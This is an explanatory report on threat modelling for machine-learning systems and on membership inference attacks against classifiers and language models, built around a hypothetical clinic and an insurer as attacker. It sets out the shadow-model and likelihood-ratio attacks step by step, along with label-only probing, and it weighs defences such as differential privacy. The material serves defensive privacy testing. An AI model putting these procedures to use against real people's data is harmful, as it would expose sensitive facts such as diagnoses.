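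The team begins by listing the assets at each stage of the life cycle, such as raw data, labelled data, weights and predictions. For each asset, it records the purpose and how the asset could fail, by accident or attack. Validation data, for instance, are labelled examples that a team sets aside to decide when to stop training. Changing even one may falsely raise the measured error and end training too early. A diagram of the live service would not include validation data.

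The team then matches each failure to one of six properties: authenticity, integrity, non-repudiation, confidentiality, availability and authorisation. Each STRIDE threat violates one of these properties; tampering, for instance, violates integrity. The team works out what would have to be true for the threat to succeed, then scores it.

The definition of confidentiality is the most original part. Let f be a labelled training set and F the model trained on it. Let F′ be a second model trained on f − {e} + {r}, where a random entry r replaces one entry e. The training set is confidential if someone who observes F can infer no more about e than someone who observes F′. At the clinic, the insurer would learn no more about the applicant from a model trained on her form than from one trained without it. Meeting this definition would rule out membership inference. Hardly any useful model could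 meet it exactly, because training depends on each record having some influence. Differential privacy instead sets a numerical limit on how much more the observer of F can infer.

Mauri and Damiani tried the method on a renewable-energy company, Light-source, which uses a model to predict equipment failures at its power plants. Devices at each plant sign their readings before sending them. They used a threat tree, a diagram that breaks an attack down into the conditions it needs, and found that an attacker could tamper with the training data by injecting false readings or flipping the labels on real ones. The signatures block the injection but not the label flipping, because the company adds the labels later on its own platform. The labelling step therefore needs its own protection.

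The scores are less convincing. The method uses DREAD, which averages five ratings from 1 to 10 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Spoofing of the training data scored 4.0 and tampering 4.4, both "medium risk". A two-point change in one rating would erase the difference. Mauri and Damiani themselves warn that DREAD can give inconsistent results because the ratings are subjective.

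Their definition of integrity has a more serious gap. It forbids changes to data by "unauthorized third parties", but the clinic's contractor is authorised, and so is a patient who fills in a form that the clinic later uses for retraining. A team that applied the definition literally would miss both. Confidentiality is also easy to overlook. *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* assigns all six threats to a deployed model and lists membership inference there, but assigns only spoofing and tampering to labelled data. None of the nine assets in the 2021 case study has information disclosure as a threat. That may be reasonable for readings from power plants, but a hospital that copied the table would overlook the disclosure of patient data.

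*Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, a later case study, named only three earlier applications of STRIDE to machine learning, one of them by Mauri and Damiani. The approach has therefore had little testing.

### Catalogues of known attacks

A catalogue can supply the specific attacks that STRIDE's six categories leave the team to think of. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues gives teams common names for attacks and a way to describe the attacker's goal and access. MITRE ATLAS is closer to a record of how attackers proceed. It grew out of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) says that the company released the matrix with MITRE, with contributions from 11 organisations, and that the two partners included only attacks they had found to be "effective against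 production ML systems". By spring 2025, Jedrzejewski and colleagues had counted 58 techniques in ATLAS, six of them specific to language models, under 14 tactics that ranged from reconnaissance to the theft of data. The OWASP AI Exchange, from a non-profit organisation for software security, is most useful for finding controls. In the copy that EXIN hosts, the controls have short names such as "obscure confidence" and "small model". The second is meant to counter membership inference and model inversion, since a smaller model has less capacity to memorise individual records.

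### Letting software look up the threats

ThreatFinderAI, a free web tool, automates the search through such catalogues. Von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, describe seven steps:

1. The user names the most important asset and the property to protect, such as the confidentiality of customer data.
2. The user draws the system with a set of 72 symbols for AI assets. The drawing should include data collection even if the publisher of a pre-trained model did the collecting.
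3. The tool reads the list of assets from the drawing.
4. It looks up threats to those assets in ATLAS, the OWASP AI Exchange and a catalogue from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.
5. The user reviews the suggestions and keeps those that apply.
6. The tool suggests controls for the relevant stage of the life cycle.
7. Experts estimate how often the remaining failures might happen and what they would cost, and the tool simulates the losses.

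To test the method, four experts modelled the threats to a platform for sharing clinical data and training models on it, and found 44. Seven people with no background in security then watched a tutorial and modelled the same platform with the tool. In the experts' judgement, four of the seven found all the relevant threats: two data scientists, a software graduate and, to the researchers' surprise, a pharmacist with little knowledge of AI. The paper's summary that participants "effectively identified all potential threats" overstates this result, since it was true of only those four.

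The test was also easier than it sounds, because the tool's catalogue of 96 threats included all 44 on the experts' list. A participant who drew the system correctly and accepted every suggestion could have found all 44, along with up to 52 others. Von der Assen and colleagues do not report how many irrelevant threats the participants kept, and nobody did the exercise without the tool for comparison. Participants rated the tool's usability between 45 and 85 out of 100, with an average of 62.

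In a second trial, a law firm considered using a language model to draft objection letters from its customer records. The tool suggested six threats to the confidentiality of those records. The firm's architect removed those that arise during model development, since the firm would not train on its customers' data, and three remained. The firm already knew about one, the theft of records from its existing database. The other two were that data could leak through the prompt and that the letters could contain sensitive material. The firm judged it feasible to anonymise prompts and review the output. Removing the development-stage threats saved time, but it also excluded anything the model's provider might have done during training, which is when someone would plant a backdoor.

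The simulated losses should be read with caution. The experts were 95% confident that the firm would face at most one copyright dispute in ten years, costing between 200,000 and 300,000 Swiss francs. The tool's pessimistic estimate, which losses should exceed only one time in five, was 582,141 francs. That is nearly twice the experts' highest cost for a dispute, and it is hard to see how it follows from their figures. Von der Assen and colleagues concede that nobody can prove such estimates correct, because there is too little data on AI risks.

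In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026), practitioners rated three methods on seven points, and ThreatFinderAI came first on every one, including low effort. They also wanted checklists and short training sessions. The ratings measure how people experienced the methods, not how many threats the methods missed.

### Threat models drafted by language models

Jedrzejewski and colleagues are designing ThreMoLIA, a tool that would use a language model to write threat models for applications that themselves contain a language model. It would retrieve design documents, diagrams and earlier threat models, pass the relevant parts to the language model, and draft a new threat model whenever the application changed. Automated checks would then give the draft a "health score".

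The researchers have so far published a plan and one small trial, in which they described a simple application to ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo and requested a threat model. The reply included options to cover the whole system or one component and a question about which catalogue to follow, but no definite choice of a method such as STRIDE. The researchers found this encouraging, but gave no figures for how many real or false threats the output contained. ChatGPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models, so the trial is a poor guide to what such a tool could do now.

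Better models alone will not solve the measurement problem. Without an agreed benchmark, a draft could get a high health score because it is complete in form, even though it omits an important attack. Retrieval could make this worse, because the tool will have no example of membership inference to retrieve if none of a company's earlier threat models mentions it.

### What practitioners know and do

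Kumar, Nystrom and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in sensitive fields such as finance, health care and government. None was a start-up, and all had fairly mature machine-learning programmes. Even so, most of the machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems, according to the summary in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026). The same paper cites Boenisch and colleagues, who interviewed 72 participants and found low awareness of security and privacy threats because functionality took priority.

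An attacker needs access as well as skills. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders could reach in one of their projects. They compared the answers with what researchers assume about six attacks, including poisoning, backdoors and membership inference. The conditions for all six existed in practice, but researchers often assumed more access than attackers would have. Many published poisoning attacks assume control over a larger share of the training data than companies let outsiders access. If an outsider could alter only 400 of the clinic's 40,000 requests (1%), an attack that needed 10% would fail.

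However, Grosse and colleagues point out that attacks with small budgets also exist. Membership inference needs only query access, and companies tended to let outsiders both query a model and see its outputs, or do neither. Respondents' knowledge of AI security made no difference to how exposed their projects were. Real exposure may be greater than the survey suggests, because the respondents were volunteers, many recruited through social media and online communities, and the questions covered public access more than insider access.

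People's trust in downloaded models also depends on how the software presents them. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) surveyed 62 people and showed them pairs of model-loading code snippets that differed only in whether a safety setting was on. The setting changed how secure they thought loading the model was. A design review should therefore check what such a setting blocks rather than rely on its name.

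### How much has to change

Microsoft now says that traditional threat models "fail to account for" attacks such as data poisoning. In 2019, Marshall and colleagues put more weight on continuity with traditional software security. The last of their eleven threats was the exploitation of ordinary software flaws, and they wrote that compromising the software beneath a model was still easier than attacking the learning directly. Grosse and colleagues likewise cite work showing that attackers in practice do not need the complicated techniques in academic papers. If the clinic's database has a weak password, an intruder can copy all 40,000 requests without having to infer who is in them.

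This is a good reason to fix the password first. Fixing it does not help against the insurer or the contractor, who already have the access they need.

Most of the necessary changes are to what goes into a threat model. The diagram has to include the suppliers of data and models, and the team needs questions about confidence scores, labels and retraining. Shostack's four questions still work, and Mauri and Damiani used STRIDE's own six categories and a threat tree to find the label-flipping problem. Microsoft's statement is a fair criticism of teams that model only the running service, but it is too strong as a judgement of the method. Microsoft also exaggerates the contrast in its current guidance when it writes that traditional threat modelling "assumes that risks can be 100% mitigated", since accepting a risk has long been an option for ordinary software.

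The case for a new approach is stronger for agents that read untrusted text and act on it, because a team cannot cleanly separate data from commands. It is also stronger when a team has to judge whether a control works. The clinic can check that its ownership rule refuses every request for another patient's form. Rounding the confidence score, which Marshall and colleagues suggest as a defence against copying the model, may also make membership inference harder, but the clinic would have to run the attack to find out by how much.

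## Membership inference against a classifier

The clinic has to attack its own model to find out how much the confidence scores reveal. Most methods for doing so derive from *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016). The researchers trained models on hospital stays and shopping records, partly through prediction services that Google and Amazon sold at the time. Customers uploaded a dataset and could then query the finished model, but they were told little or nothing about what kind of model it was. The researchers attacked these models using only such queries.

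### What membership reveals

A model can reveal sensitive facts about people whose records its owner never had. If the model links a visible symptom to a disease, anyone who sees the symptom can guess the disease, and leaving one patient out of the training data would not change that. Shokri and colleagues set this kind of inference aside because they wanted to measure the extra risk a person takes by letting someone train a model on her record.

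Membership inference can reveal a patient's diagnosis, as with a model trained only on patients of a clinic's HIV service. The attacker's copy of a patient's record might contain only her age, weight and a few blood values. If he learns that a hospital used the record to train a model that chooses doses of an HIV drug, he knows that she has HIV.

### Shadow models

The attacker sees the target model's outputs but doesn't know which of them belong to training records. Shokri and colleagues solved this by training imitations of the target, called shadow models, on data they had chosen themselves. An insurer attacking the clinic would proceed as follows:

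1. He collects forms like the clinic's, perhaps from his own claims files, and labels them urgent or routine.
2. He trains several shadow models, each on a different random selection of the forms, using the same service or the same kind of model as the clinic.
3. He submits to each shadow model the forms he trained it on and an equal number he held back. He marks the outputs "in" or "out".
4. He trains an attack model on these marked outputs, with a separate one for each label, to predict "in" or "out" from the scores.
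5. He submits the applicant's form to the clinic and runs the resulting score through the attack model.

The insurer doesn't need real forms if he can query the target often enough. Shokri and colleagues started with random shopping records and altered them until the target classified them with reasonable confidence. When attacks built on these synthetic records identified a record as part of a Google model's training data, they were correct 90% of the time, compared with 94% for attacks built on real data. Each synthetic record took 156 queries on average, so the 30,000 they made would have needed more than four million queries. A limit on queries would stop this version of the attack, but not the version that uses real forms.

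Shokri and colleagues tested their attack on equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing would be right half the time. They reported precision, the share of records identified as members that really were members. For models that sorted shoppers into 100 types, the median precision across types was 94% on Google's service and 74% on Amazon's default setting. For a Google model that predicted which of 100 procedures a Texas hospital patient had undergone, precision exceeded 70% for half of the procedures and 85% for more than 20.

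Precision was much lower when a model had fewer classes to choose from, as the Google models trained on shopping records show:

| Number of classes | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Precision of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% |
| 20 | 100% | 78.1% | 59.0% |
| 50 | 100% | 69.3% | 86.0% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |

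The first row looks reassuring for the clinic's two-class model, but the gap between the two accuracies, a sign of overfitting, also grows down the table. An overfitted model has learned details of its training records that do not carry over to new ones. The table cannot separate the effect of overfitting from that of the number of classes. Overfitting does not fully explain the leakage either, because the Google model leaked more than a more overfitted Amazon model.

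### Why average accuracy misleads

A second reason not to rely on the first row is that a precision of 50.5% is an average over all the records. An attack that fails on most people may still expose a few with near certainty.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time for any user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is useful to an attacker.

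Real attacks have the same problem. The simplest one labels every record whose loss is below some threshold as a member. Carlini and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and it was right about 60% of the time. But among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, which should have been the surest members, it was right only about 48% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. Its successes came from photographs with a high loss, which were reliably non-members. Identifying non-members is of little use to an insurer that wants to know who was a patient.

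Carlini and colleagues therefore proposed reporting two rates together. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that the attack wrongly labels as members, and the true-positive rate is the share of members that it correctly identifies. The tester fixes the false-positive rate at a very low value, such as 0.1%, and reports the true-positive rate. Random guessing at that setting would also identify 0.1% of members.

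### The likelihood-ratio attack

A single threshold for all records fails because some records are easy to classify. A request that mentions crushing chest pain may get an "urgent" score of 0.99 whether or not the clinic trained on it. An unusual request might get 0.80 from a model that wasn't trained on it and 0.98 from one that was. The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) of Carlini and colleagues compares the target model's score for a record with the scores typical for that record.

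The attacker trains many shadow models, half with the record in question and half without it. He collects each model's confidence p in the record's true label. Confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, and so do badly suited to a bell curve, so he converts them to log(p/(1 − p)). The loss is −log p, so this is the loss on a different scale. He fits one bell curve to the converted scores from the "in" models and another to those from the "out" models. Finally, he queries the target and computes

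Λ = (height of the "in" curve at the target's score) / (height of the "out" curve at the same score)

If Λ is above a chosen threshold, he accuses.

Suppose the insurer does this for the unusual request, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. On the converted scale, the "out" curve is centred at 1.4 (a score of 0.80) and the "in" curve at 3.9 (a score of 0.98). The clinic's model returns 0.99, which becomes 4.6. This is 3.2 above the centre of the "out" curve but only 0.7 above the centre of the "in" curve, so Λ is about 130. For the chest-pain request, both curves are centred near 4.6, so Λ is close to 1 and the same score of 0.99 is almost no evidence either way.

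Carlini and colleagues compared the attack with earlier ones, using 256 shadow models. CIFAR-100 is a similar collection of photographs with 100 classes.

| Attack | Average accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Members found at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-10 | Members found at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold for all records | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
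| Likelihood ratio | 63.8% | 8.4% | 27.6% |

The likelihood-ratio attack was about four percentage points more accurate on average than Shokri and colleagues' attack, but it found 28 times as many CIFAR-10 members. It found 33.2% of members in the Texas hospital records, although Carlini and colleagues consider that dataset too simple to generalise from. On a small language model, it found only 1.4% of members.

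The attacker needs less inside knowledge than the set-up suggests. The attack worked just as well when the shadow models' data did not overlap with the target's, and only slightly less well when the attacker guessed the wrong model design, with the true-positive rate falling from 5% to 4% in one test. It worked less well when the attacker's data came from a different kind of source, as it would for an insurer whose claims forms are worded very differently from the clinic's booking forms. The attacker could also train all the shadow models before choosing whom to investigate, using only "out" models. This version takes less computation and found at most a fifth fewer members.

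### Stronger attacks, and weaker results

The main obstacle for attackers was the amount of computation required. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reduced it by making the shadow models resemble the target. The attacker first trains a model to reproduce the target's scores on the attacker's own data, which shows how the target scores non-members. The attacker then trains that model further on selected records to show how the target would score members, and ten such pairs of models are enough. When the attacker knew the candidate records in advance, the attack found 3.61% of CIFAR-10 members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, against 2.60% for the likelihood-ratio attack on the same models. It took 7 hours on one graphics processor instead of 142.

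The gain was larger when the attacker had to prepare without knowing the candidates. In this setting, the imitative attack found 3.42% of members, compared with 0.94% for the likelihood-ratio attack and 1.84% for the previous best, the proxy attack from *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (2025). The proxy attack uses similar records that the attacker did train on to estimate how the target would score a member.

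A design team can slow the imitative attack by limiting queries. The likelihood-ratio attack can work with a single query to the target, but imitation requires the target's scores on the attacker's whole dataset. If the insurer had 10,000 forms and the clinic allowed five queries a day, he would need more than five years with one account.

The likelihood-ratio attack remains the usual benchmark. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) says it is widely regarded as the closest practical measure of how vulnerable a record is, particularly a rare one. But most published results come from models that a careful company would not deploy. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 after training the target more carefully. They first added standard measures against overfitting,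 such as random changes to the training images, and then also fine-tuned a model pretrained on a large public dataset.

| Training method | Accuracy on new images | Loss on new images ÷ loss on training images | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 93.6% | 71.0 | 10.3% |
| With measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.7% |
| Fine-tuned as well | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.5% |

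In the last row, which resembles the clinic's approach, the model became both more accurate and harder to attack. But even 0.5% is five times what guessing would achieve, and in a training set of 40,000 it would be about 200 people.

### How often an accusation is right

The true- and false-positive rates do not tell the insurer how far to trust an accusation. He also needs to know what share of his candidates are members before he starts, which statisticians call the base rate. If that share is π,

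precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. Take an attack with a true-positive rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and 100,000 candidates:

| Members among the candidates | Correct accusations | False accusations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (one in two) | 5,000 | 50 | 99% |
| 1,000 (one in a hundred) | 100 | 99 | 50% |

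The attack is the same in both rows. In the second, non-members outnumber members 99 to 1, so even a tiny false-positive rate produces as many false positives as true positives. Laboratory tests usually use equal numbers of members and non-members, so they resemble the first row.

Attackers also have trouble achieving the false-positive rate they want, because they do not know which records are in the target's training set and have to choose the threshold using their shadow models. Jebreel and Sánchez aimed for 0.001% on the models with measures against overfitting and got 0.033% on average. Average precision was 91% when one candidate in ten was a member and 67% when one in a hundred was. The records the attack flagged at such strict thresholds also changed a good deal between training runs.

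Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership*, conclude that membership inference is a weak threat in practice. They count an attack as a genuine threat only if it works on an accurate model without much overfitting, takes less computation than training the target model, and reaches 95% precision when one candidate in ten is a member. They also require the training data to cover a whole population because otherwise, they argue, an attacker can't be sure that a matching record belongs to the intended person rather than to someone similar. But if the data do cover everyone, the attacker already knows that the person is a member.

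This is a good argument against treating every successful laboratory attack as a privacy disaster, but it is less convincing for the HIV service. Jebreel and colleagues accept that membership can violate privacy when the dataset comes from a sensitive setting, and there the attacker has no further attribute to infer. Their 95% threshold suits someone who has to prove membership, which an insurer deciding whether to raise a premium does not. If one applicant in a hundred is a patient of the service and the attack raises that probability to 50%, the insurer has learned a great deal, and half of the people it penalises will not be patients.

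The base rate also depends on what the attacker already knows. An applicant who lists the clinic as her healthcare provider is far more likely to be in its data than a random resident of the city. The clinic cannot control what the attacker knows, so it should calculate precision for several base rates, including a high one.

### The limit that differential privacy sets

All the results so far concern particular attacks, and someone may invent a better one. Differential privacy limits every attack at once. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, give the standard definition. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let A be the training procedure, which involves some randomness. A is differentially private if, for every set E of possible results,

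Pr[A(D) is in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) is in E] + δ

Epsilon (ε) sets the limit, and δ is a small allowance for failure, often around 0.00001. To apply this to membership inference, let D include the applicant's form and D′ leave it out, and let E be all the models that would lead the insurer to accuse her. The probability on the left is then the true-positive rate and the one on the right is the false-positive rate, so

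TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

At ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can find more than about 0.27% of members. If we ignore δ, an attack can multiply the odds that someone is a member by at most e^ε. An applicant's 1% chance of being a member would rise to at most 2.7%, regardless of what the insurer knows or how many models he trains.

The protection weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 4 the limit is 5.5%. At ε = 8, e^ε is nearly 3,000 and the formula gives 298%, which is meaningless as a limit. Applying the definition instead to the models that would *not* lead to an accusation gives a limit of 99.97%, which is almost no limit.

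The guarantee also covers only one record, and some of the clinic's patients have sent several requests. For a patient with three, the clinic must apply the definition three times, so ε = 1 protects her only as well as ε = 3 would protect a single record. The clinic could avoid this by counting all of a patient's requests as one record, but it would then need to add more noise.

At each step, the usual training method, DP-SGD, calculates how each record in a small batch would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the average. This limits any single record's influence, but the model also learns less from all of the records. Modi and colleagues cite a best CIFAR-10 accuracy of 60% at ε of about 1, compared with over 99% without privacy. Getting above 80% took an ε of about 8.

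The loss of accuracy from differentially private training may be shrinking. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports 82.96% accuracy at ε = 1 for a new method, against 56.4% for DP-SGD. The same kind of model exceeds 95% with ordinary training. These figures are for photographs and may be a poor guide to booking forms. In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) propose testing private methods on a wider range of datasets, with and without extra data. The clinic would have to measure the loss of accuracy on its own requests, especially the urgent ones.

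A large ε can still be worth having, because measured attacks often succeed far less than the limit allows. Carlini and colleagues found that very little noise reduced their attack to chance, even though the provable ε was enormous. In one low-noise setting, the classifier's accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 77.1%. But Modi and colleagues point to tests with planted, atypical records, such as mislabelled images, in which the measured leakage came within about 30% of the provable ε. The weak attack results for ordinary records therefore do not extend to the most unusual patient in the data.

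### Four design choices

The clinic can test most of its options before launch and, unlike the insurer, it knows who the members are. It could train on a random 20,000 of its requests, hold back the other 20,000 and run the likelihood-ratio attack. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack would wrongly label 20 of the held-back requests as members, enough for a usable estimate. The clinic could not measure a rate of 0.001%, because the expected number of errors would be only 0.2.

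The clinic can prevent a record from leaking through the model by leaving it out of the training data. Before running any attack, the team can write down what someone would learn from knowing that a person's record was in the training data. If they would learn a diagnosis, the clinic could train on requests from all its departments, so that membership no longer points to one disease. To decide whether to include the sensitive records, it can train one model with them and one without, then compare how often each misses an urgent case. If the difference is negligible, the clinic has little reason to risk including them.

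**How far to let the model overfit.** Comparing accuracy on training records with accuracy on new ones, the usual check for overfitting, can miss a model's vulnerability to membership inference. In Jebreel and Sánchez's original set-up, accuracy fell only from 99.9% on training images to 93.6% on new ones, but the average loss was 71 times higher on the new images. They found that this loss ratio closely tracked the attack's success, and a team can compute it in minutes. A high ratio is a good reason to retrain, but a team with a low ratio should still run the attack, because the ratio only compares averages. Carlini and colleagues found two models with the same gap in accuracy, one of them 100 times as vulnerable as the other.

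**Small groups and outliers.** To see which records are most exposed, Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 unusual images to the CIFAR-10 training data. Photographs from another collection were somewhat easier to detect than ordinary ones, and deliberately mislabelled photographs were much easier. At the clinic, the equivalents would be a request from a patient with a rare disease and a request that the nurse marked wrongly. Correcting wrong labels helps both privacy and accuracy. Removing the rare patient's request protects her but may make the model worse at recognising similar patients.

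Modi and colleagues automated the removal by dropping the records with the most extreme scores during private training. Known attacks that plant an unusual record then detected almost nothing, and the formal guarantee stayed the same. They report only mild harm to minority groups when the groups were large enough or the method dropped few records. Earlier work found that removing the most exposed records can expose others, so the clinic should run the attack again after any removal. It should also count the exposed patients in each group, because even if only 0.5% of patients are exposed overall, most of them could have the same rare condition.

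**How much of the score to return.** Shokri and colleagues tested several restrictions on the scores returned by a model trained on the Texas hospital records. For comparison, they tried regularisation, which reduces overfitting by discouraging large weights during training.

| Change | Model's accuracy on new records | Average accuracy of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 83% |
| Scores rounded to one decimal place | 55% | 81% |
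| Most likely class and its score only | 55% | 82% |
| Most likely class only, no score | 55% | 73% |
| Moderate regularisation | 56% | 66% |
| Strong regularisation | 35% | 52% |

Rounding, the defence that Marshall and colleagues suggested against copying, made almost no difference here. Removing the score altogether helped more, but less than moderate regularisation, which did not reduce the classifier's accuracy. These results are average accuracies for an old attack, so the clinic would need to repeat the comparison at a low false-positive rate.

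Hiding the confidence score fails because an attacker can estimate it from labels alone. The insurer submits the applicant's form, gets "urgent", and submits altered copies until the answer changes to "routine". If it takes many alterations to change the label, the model was probably very confident. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) found that such attacks matched earlier attacks that used full confidence scores, and that they also worked on data other than images.

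The clinic still gains something by removing the score. According to *OSLO* (2024), earlier label-only attacks typically needed many queries and found few members at low false-positive rates. A limit of five forms a day does little against an insurer who can read the score, but it would slow one who must submit hundreds of altered copies. *OSLO* also introduced a label-only attack that needs only one query, however, so the clinic should not rely on the limit alone. It should take the score off the confirmation page and still fix the overfitting.

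### When a model counts as anonymous

European data protection law gives the clinic another reason to keep the results of these tests. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data but not anonymous data, so whether it applies to a model trained on patients' records depends on whether the model itself is anonymous. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, rejected the view that such models are always anonymous and told regulators to decide case by case (EDPB, 2024).

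The Opinion dates from 17 December 2024, according to IAPP's *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*. Hunton's *EDPB Publishes Opinion on Processing of Personal Data* summarises its two-part test. The first part is the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, including by probabilistic means. The second is the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* explains that both must be "insignificant" and that the organisation responsible has to show this with evidence. Mondaq's *Unwrapping the EDPB's guidance on AI models and data protection* lists membership inference among the attacks to take into account.

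The commentaries give no number for "insignificant", so the clinic faces the same difficulty as with EN 304 223. It would have a strong case for a model trained with ε = 1, since no attack could do much better than guessing. A fine-tuned model that exposes 0.5% of members at 0.1% false positives is harder to judge. Jebreel and colleagues note that under the GDPR, the relevant means are those an attacker is reasonably likely to use, taking account of their cost, and they consider attacks that require many shadow models too expensive to qualify. That is harder to argue now that a better attack on a small image classifier has cut the computing time from six days to seven hours.

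## Membership inference against language models

The classifiers in those experiments went over a modest number of records many times. A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, and produces text by doing this repeatedly. Developers first pre-train it on a vast collection of text, much of it from the web, and by contrast usually go through that collection about once. They then fine-tune it on a much smaller set.

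Suppose the clinic wants a language model to draft referral letters from its doctors' notes. An attacker with a copy of one note can submit it, read the probability the model gave each token, and look for signs that the note was in the training data. The attack's success depends heavily on whether the note was used in pre-training or fine-tuning.

### Close to guessing on pre-trained models

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five attacks on the Pythia models, the largest of which has 12 billion weights. Pythia's developers trained the models on the Pile, a public collection of text with a separate test portion, so the researchers knew which documents were members. The simplest attack used a document's average loss. Another subtracted the loss that a second model gave the same document, to allow for text that is easy for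 any model to predict.

The attacks were evaluated by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives 0.5. Against the largest model, the best attack reached 0.579 on Wikipedia articles and 0.559 on medical papers from PubMed Central. No attack exceeded 0.6 except on code from GitHub.

One reason is that a single training pass over a huge collection leaves little trace of any one document in the model. When Duan and colleagues attacked other models whose developers had repeated the training data, the attacks' AUC rose with the number of passes.

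The other reason is that non-member text often closely resembles member text. On average, more than 30% of the seven-word sequences in the held-out Wikipedia articles also appeared somewhere in the training data, because people quote each other and reuse stock phrases. When the researchers kept only non-members with little overlap, one attack's AUC on PubMed Central rose from 0.512 to 0.792. But overlap does not fully explain the results, since GitHub code had the highest overlap, 77%, and was still the easiest to attack.

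The attacks were also very sensitive to exact wording. The researchers replaced one random token in each member document. The reference-based attack then flagged fewer than 1% of the altered documents, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of real non-members. An insurer with a slightly different copy of a note would therefore probably learn nothing from this attack. The model could still have learned the diagnosis in the note, so a failed attack is weak evidence that the information is safe.

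### Members and non-members from different dates

Some earlier papers had reported AUCs above 0.7 on pre-trained models. Duan and colleagues suspected that these results were due to the choice of non-members. Researchers often don't have a list of a model's training data, so the earlier studies had used documents from before the model's cut-off date as members and later ones as non-members.

To see what difference this makes, Duan and colleagues kept their Wikipedia members, from before March 2020, and replaced the non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards. The same attack on the same model then scored 0.796 instead of 0.579, partly because it was detecting the articles' dates. An article about an event in 2023 cannot be in a collection from 2020, so it can be ruled out without querying the model. Duan and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier experiments exactly, so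 they leave open whether dates explain all of the difference.

A design team can check for this flaw by trying to separate the two groups without the model. If a simple word-counting program can separate them, a high AUC is weak evidence of memorisation by the model.

The problem persists in recent work. In *G-Drift MIA*, Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) propose an attack that slightly changes a model's weights to make it worse at one answer, then measures how far its internal values move. They fine-tuned models on question-and-answer pairs. For non-members, they used facts from after pre-training and questions paired with wrong answers, which they regard as coming from the same distribution as the members. But a model can give "Paris" a higher probability than "Lyon" as the capital of France without having seen that pair in fine-tuning, so their test may partly measure ordinary knowledge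 rather than membership.

Dates also make it hard to prove that a developer trained on someone's data. Suppose a patients' forum suspects that a developer used its posts, and an attack gives those posts high scores. To measure the attack's error rate, the forum needs similar posts that the developer certainly did not use. Posts written after the model's release could not have been used, but they differ in date. Older posts are similar, but the developer may have collected them too. The high scores are therefore a good reason to question the developer, but they do not prove that it used the posts. The forum could have avoided this problem by planning ahead, for instance by writing two versions of a sentence in each post, publishing one at random and keeping the other for comparison.

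Testing many documents together gives a stronger signal, but the comparison must still be fair. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that attacks on language models work, but only when the attacker has multiple documents to test. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width and the documents are independent, averaging the scores of 100 documents raises the AUC from 0.55 to about 0.90. The stronger signal matters more to a publisher with thousands of articles than to a patient with three notes.

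### A stronger attack at scale

Duan and colleagues tried only attacks that need little compute, so a stronger attack might have succeeded. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tested this in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025). They used the likelihood-ratio attack, which compares the target model with models trained with and without the document in question. They trained more than 4,000 models, with between 10 million and 1 billion weights, on up to about 50 million samples of web text. They assigned the samples to each model at random, so an attack could not identify members by date.

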